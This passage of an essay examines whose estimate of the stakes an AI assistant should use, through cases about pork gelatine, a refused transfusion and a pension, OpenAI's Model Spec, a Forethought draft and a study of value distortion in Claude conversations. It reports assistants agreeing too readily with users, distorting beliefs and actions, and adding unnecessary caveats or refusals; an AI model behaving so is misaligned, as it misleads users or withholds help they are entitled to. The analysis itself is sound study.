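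It differs in two relevant ways. First, the benchmark defines what counts as a safety risk to the group, so a harm that exists only because of a person's convictions may not count. Second, it counts only refusal as success. An assistant that declined every question from a diabetic or pregnant user would pass, even if the user understood the risk and wanted the answer. A test of deference would need matching cases in which the user's estimate of the harm is lower than the developer's and the assistant should help.

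In medicine, the patient may not be the one instructing the model. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, gave GPT-4 the case of a healthy 14-year-old boy who is short but not unusually so, and whose doctor is considering growth hormone. The injections might add a couple of centimetres or nothing, and side effects are rare. The researchers told the model to take the view of the doctor, then the insurance company, then the boy's parents. They use the case to illustrate how readily a model can be steered to argue from different values, a flexibility they consider desirable in principle.

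A model can argue for the parents without understanding them. Yu and colleagues didn't ask real parents or insurers whether GPT-4 had represented them correctly, and they didn't write a prompt for the boy, who might think two centimetres well worth the injections. A model given no such prompt isn't neutral either. Yu and colleagues note that InstructGPT, a predecessor of today's assistants, learned which answers to prefer from about 40 hired contractors. Its starting estimate of what matters came partly from those contractors and the company that instructed them.

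Other researchers have compared models with clinicians on a harder case. A young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses supplements, and the question is whether to feed her through a tube against her will. Among clinicians, 47% stressed her autonomy and 53% stressed the duty to prevent imminent harm. The fourteen language models tested also disagreed. Some recommended forcing treatment, and others recommended deferring to her or waiting. Some also mentioned legal liability, which is a stake for the hospital, although the patient bears the risk of the decision.

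The same researchers propose a large library of such cases, with answers from clinicians, patients, insurers and others, so that a hospital could see whose choices a model's answers most resemble. The library would expose a model that reliably sides with insurers, but it would do less for individual patients. Patients can differ as widely as those in Alonso-Coello and colleagues' warfarin study did, so a model could match the majority of patients on every case and still give bad advice to many of them.

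## Developers' written rules and what happens in use

Philosophers and hospitals haven't agreed on whose estimate of the stakes to use, but companies that release assistants have to decide how they should behave, and some have published rules. Anthropic released a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Fortune (2026) describes it as a layered system and reports that Anthropic expects it to change as the company's thinking develops. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long set of instructions for the models behind ChatGPT, with sample replies marked as good or bad. It is detailed enough that a reader can work out roughly what an assistant following it would tell the user with the capsule, the Jehovah's Witness who refuses red cells, and Daniel, who wants to put his retirement savings into shares.

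Assistants may not behave as their developers' written rules require. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a public framework for how models should behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully reflect it. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI has also updated the Spec since the version of 27 October 2025, adding principles for users aged 13 to 17 and a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", so some details may now differ from that version.

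### Who can change which rule

The October 2025 version gives each rule one of five levels of authority. Nobody in a conversation can change a root rule, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. App makers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models (OpenAI calls them "developers"), can change rules at the next level. Users can change the rules below that by asking. Even a hint can override the lowest rules, called guidelines. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing. This is one of the mixtures suggested for the capsule, in which the AI developer sets limits and the user's stakes set the level of caution within them.

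If a user hasn't said what they want, the assistant should assume they have the preferences of an "average, reasonable human being" and avoid trivial questions. This default bases caution on a typical user's stakes rather than the developer's. It resembles the American rule that doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, and both fail people whose stakes are unusual and who don't think to mention them.

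### The capsule

The rule most relevant to the capsule is OpenAI's guideline about uncertainty, which says the assistant should mention its doubts whenever they would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake would be worse for the user. OpenAI's examples of bad consequences range from embarrassment to financial cost and serious physical harm. They don't include breaking a religious rule, but it is natural to count that too once a user has said that pork is forbidden to them.

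The guideline also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't determine what to do at 93% confidence, because that depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. If hedging reduces the value of a correct answer from 1 to 0.9 and halves the harm of a wrong one, both columns of the table fit OpenAI's ranking.

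| Reply at 93% confidence | Expected value if L = 4 | Expected value if L = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | +0.65 | −6.00 |
| Hedged answer | +0.70 | −2.63 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant uses the developer's estimate of the stakes, it should hedge; if it uses the user's, it should not answer. A hedge that gave the 7% chance of error would let the user decide, but by default the assistant should avoid percentages and use phrases such as "I think", which could mean 93% or 70% confidence. This default makes some sense because models can be overconfident, but people with unusual stakes, who most need the number, won't get it unless they ask.

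The assistant should also look things up when it isn't confident, especially if an error could do real harm. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The assistant should ask for the name of the medicine. Guessing and simply declining both count as violations. By the same reasoning, an assistant that doesn't know which brand of capsule the user has should ask.

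### The transfusion

In the transfusion case, OpenAI's fixed rules treat death as the most serious harm. A root rule requires the assistant to try to prevent imminent real-world harm and to avoid advice that could cause immediate physical injury if it were wrong. Receiving forbidden blood doesn't obviously count as harm under this rule, so the rule applies the developer's estimate of the stakes, and the patient can't change the rule.

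However, the same rule forbids the assistant from being judgmental or prescribing a solution, and another forbids it from giving definitive medical advice. In one example, a user asks whether to break up with a partner, and OpenAI wants the assistant to reply that only the user can decide. An assistant following these rules would probably explain the 10% risk of death, suggest asking the surgeon about alternatives to red cells, and leave the decision to the patient without urging the transfusion.

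The rules are less clear about a patient who wants help carrying out the refusal, for instance by writing a card like Mrs Malette's. The assistant is supposed to refuse a request only when a rule requires it. But the section on risky situations has no example of someone declining treatment for religious reasons, and an assistant might treat the card as a step towards a preventable death. If two root rules conflict, the assistant should default to inaction. Without the card, this patient could be given the transfusion they refuse, because doctors may lawfully transfuse an unconscious person who has left no instructions.

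The patient's explanation may not help either. OpenAI tells the assistant not to let a user's arguments change how it interprets higher-level rules, even if the user claims that thousands of people will die otherwise. This is a reasonable defence against manipulation, since anyone can type such a claim, but it means that a sincere statement of the stakes can't override a fixed rule either.

OpenAI's root rules cover immediate danger to the user as well as weapons and violence against other people, so they don't follow Mill's line between risks to oneself and risks to others. OpenAI allows more latitude for slower risks to the user. If someone who takes fentanyl twice a week asks whether that is bad, the assistant should explain the danger and mention sources of support without condemning the person. The assistant should also consider what third parties plausibly want when it interprets a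 request, so the guests who eat halal at the curious user's party give it some reason for caution.

### The pension

The rule against definitive professional advice also applies to Daniel, and he can't lift it, though an app maker can. The assistant should still give him more than a disclaimer. When a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, OpenAI wants the assistant to mention that index funds suit most people better, offer to set out the case for and against buying, and ask what interested the user in the stock. OpenAI counts a reply that only lists the limits of the assistant's role as a violation.

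In another of its examples, closer to Daniel's situation, a frustrated user asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. The same user had said earlier that saving for a home and having a stable income were top priorities. The assistant should point out the conflict before drafting anything, then respect the user's decision once they understand the concern. In Daniel's case, the assistant would point out that a fall in share prices could leave him with less than he needs to live on.

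That warning is based on what Daniel himself stands to lose, but the assistant can give it only if he has mentioned how much he needs. An EU adviser has to ask about his ability to bear losses before recommending anything, whereas OpenAI's assistant only has to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. With a pension at stake, the question is clearly worth asking, but an assistant that took Daniel for an average investor might not ask it.

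### Asking for more caution, and for less

On paper, users can add caution more easily than they can remove it.

| Rule | Who can relax it? | Can a user ask for something stricter? |
|---|---|---|
| Mention doubts that matter to the user | The user or app maker, even by a hint | Yes |
| Give no definitive medical, legal or financial advice | The app maker | Yes |
| Try to prevent imminent physical harm | Nobody | Yes |

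If a user says, "Don't tell me a medicine is pork-free unless you're at least 99% sure," the assistant should comply unless a higher-level instruction conflicts with the request. Such conflicts can easily arise in an app. For example, a pharmacy chain could tell its chatbot never to send customers to manufacturers, and the chain's instructions take priority over the customer's.

The pharmacy's chatbot should at least tell the customer that it can't pursue the question about gelatine, though it may keep quiet if the pharmacy has marked its instruction as confidential. OpenAI gives a similar example of an app that allows only metric units. If a user asks for a distance in miles, the assistant should say that it can't give miles instead of silently answering in kilometres.

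OpenAI gives app makers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose them to competitors. Competition is a weaker check on apps that take too little care, because few customers will find out what was in the capsule. OpenAI promises people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in ChatGPT, and encourages app makers to do the same but doesn't require it. The British government chose not to require gelatine on labels on the grounds that it isn't a safety matter, so information about it may not count as safety-critical anyway.

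The assistant must also be able to do what the user asks. In Moon's experiments, stating a confidence threshold had little effect on small models. OpenAI tells the assistant to say so when it can't carry out an instruction, so an assistant that can't distinguish 93% confidence from 99% should tell the user. That would be more useful than promising to be strict, but a model that judges its own confidence badly may also fail to detect the problem.

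### When an assistant should challenge a decision

In April 2026 a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that researches the transition to advanced AI, spent a couple of days drafting rules for assistants that advise on important decisions. The researcher called the conclusions very tentative. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) sets out the rules and compares the behaviour the researcher wanted with replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in four scenarios. The three assistants tended to start a detailed analysis without asking whether the person was approaching the decision in the right way.

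Under the draft rules, an assistant should be more willing to disagree when more is at stake. It should ask whether the way someone is deciding suits the decision's importance, for instance whether they should be deciding quickly, alone or with so little information. But if the user still wants help with something the assistant disagrees with, it should help, because "it's their decision, not yours".

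In one scenario, an executive at an AI company has to divide computing power between teams. The executive dismisses the safety team's worries as science fiction and asks the assistant how to justify giving that team very little. In Forethought's model reply, the assistant objects that many experts take those worries seriously, then suggests an honest way to explain the decision.

Under this approach, the assistant uses its own estimate of the stakes to decide how hard to push back, but the user decides what happens. This works well for Daniel. The assistant could ask whether he has talked to an adviser and what he would live on after a crash, then explain how to buy the shares if he still wants them.

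The capsule case shows a weakness, because an assistant that considers gelatine trivial has no reason to slow down even when the user thinks the decision is serious. Whether the assistant challenges the user should therefore depend on the larger of the two estimates, as with checks on a user's competence. The transfusion case shows another weakness, because the draft makes an exception for help that would violate the assistant's "harmlessness principles". If those principles count only physical harm, the developer's estimate of the stakes could still decide whether the patient gets help with the card.

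Forethought suggests asking whether the user would be grateful for the challenge, now or in hindsight. That test works well for a single question about alternatives to red cells, and a Jehovah's Witness who has already answered it would be unlikely to welcome it again. Three of the four scenarios involve decisions that mainly affect other people, such as pausing AI development, so they support challenging an executive more strongly than challenging a patient.

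### What users hand over to an assistant

All these rules assume that a user arrives with values of their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often conversations with Claude might distort those values. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, using software that summarised them without showing researchers the users' messages. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the potential for distortion in the rest from "none" to "severe".

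They looked for three risks: that a conversation would give the user false beliefs, that the user would let the assistant make their value judgements, and that the user would hand over actions that should express their values. A user who regularly asks the assistant what is right or wrong would get a "moderate" rating for value judgements, while one who says they trust only the assistant's ethical guidance would get a "severe" rating.

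Severe cases were rare. The risk of false beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower but still above 1 in 10,000. Rates were much higher on personal subjects once moderate cases were included:

| Subject of conversation | Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
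| Society and culture | About 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Software development | Below 1% |

These ratings describe what could happen, but Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, or about 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. Some users had sent messages that the assistant wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". The assistant had apparently failed to express what mattered to these users, even though they had approved the words.

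They detected no cases in which a user's value judgements had been distorted, but they warn that some may have gone undetected. Regret is a poor way to detect this kind of change. Users can recognise that sending a message they dislike was a mistake, but they are unlikely to regret adopting the assistant's view of what matters if they now share that view.

The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and by this measure a rating of "moderate" agrees with either "mild" or "severe". The screening step also missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations.

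### Stakes that came from the assistant

This matters for deference because a user may repeat an estimate of the stakes that they learned from the assistant. Suppose a user who has always avoided pork asks how much the gelatine in a capsule matters. The assistant replies that the amount is tiny and most people wouldn't worry. A week later the user says, "I'm not that fussy about gelatine." An assistant with a memory now sets L at 4 and answers at 93% confidence. It appears to be deferring to the user, but it is using an estimate that originally came from the developer.

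An assistant can also make someone more fearful. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations most often risked distorting users' beliefs because the assistant agreed too readily with what the user already thought. In most of the patterns they identified, the problem grew as the conversation went on. An assistant could agree just as readily with a user with scrupulosity who asks whether even a 1 in 10,000 chance of pork is a grave sin. If it keeps agreeing, the user's stated L may rise with every message.

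Some changes of this kind are legitimate. If the assistant describes the Kuwait ruling and the opinions against it, and the user accepts the ruling after thinking it over, the new estimate of the stakes is the user's own. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, and their lowest risk rating covers conversations in which the assistant offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. An assistant can reduce the danger by asking how serious the user thinks an error would be before giving its own view. If it stores the answer, it should also record whether the user had already heard its opinion.

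The figures also don't justify a general distrust of what users say. About 95% of health conversations showed no moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds, so a developer that overrode users' stated stakes because the assistant might have shaped them would be wrong about most users. The study can't identify the exceptions, because a transcript rarely shows what a person valued beforehand. Each rating also covered a single conversation, and gentle influence over months could be undetectable in any one of them.

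### Training on what users like

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that users approved of those with a moderate or severe risk more often than usual. A developer that trained its assistant to win approval could therefore end up with one that is too willing to decide for people. The proportion of risky conversations in this set also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

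User approval can also affect how cautious an assistant is. In March 2026 OpenAI responded to user feedback by updating GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing. The update is evidence that at least some users found ChatGPT too cautious. OpenAI gave no figures, so it isn't clear how many caveats were unnecessary, or for whom. Advice to "check with the manufacturer" may be the most useful sentence in the reply for the Muslim user, even if most people who ask about a capsule may not need it.

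A change to ChatGPT in January shows how a setting chosen for the average user can affect people who asked for something else. OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking at its Standard and Light settings because users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake and didn't restore it until 4 February, more than three weeks later. Thinking time isn't the same as caution, but people who had chosen the slower setting got less thinking time than they asked for, and they would have had trouble noticing this from the answers.

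User feedback will tend to favour less caution, even if developers read it carefully, because users can complain about warnings they see but may give a thumbs-up to a confident answer without realising it was wrong.
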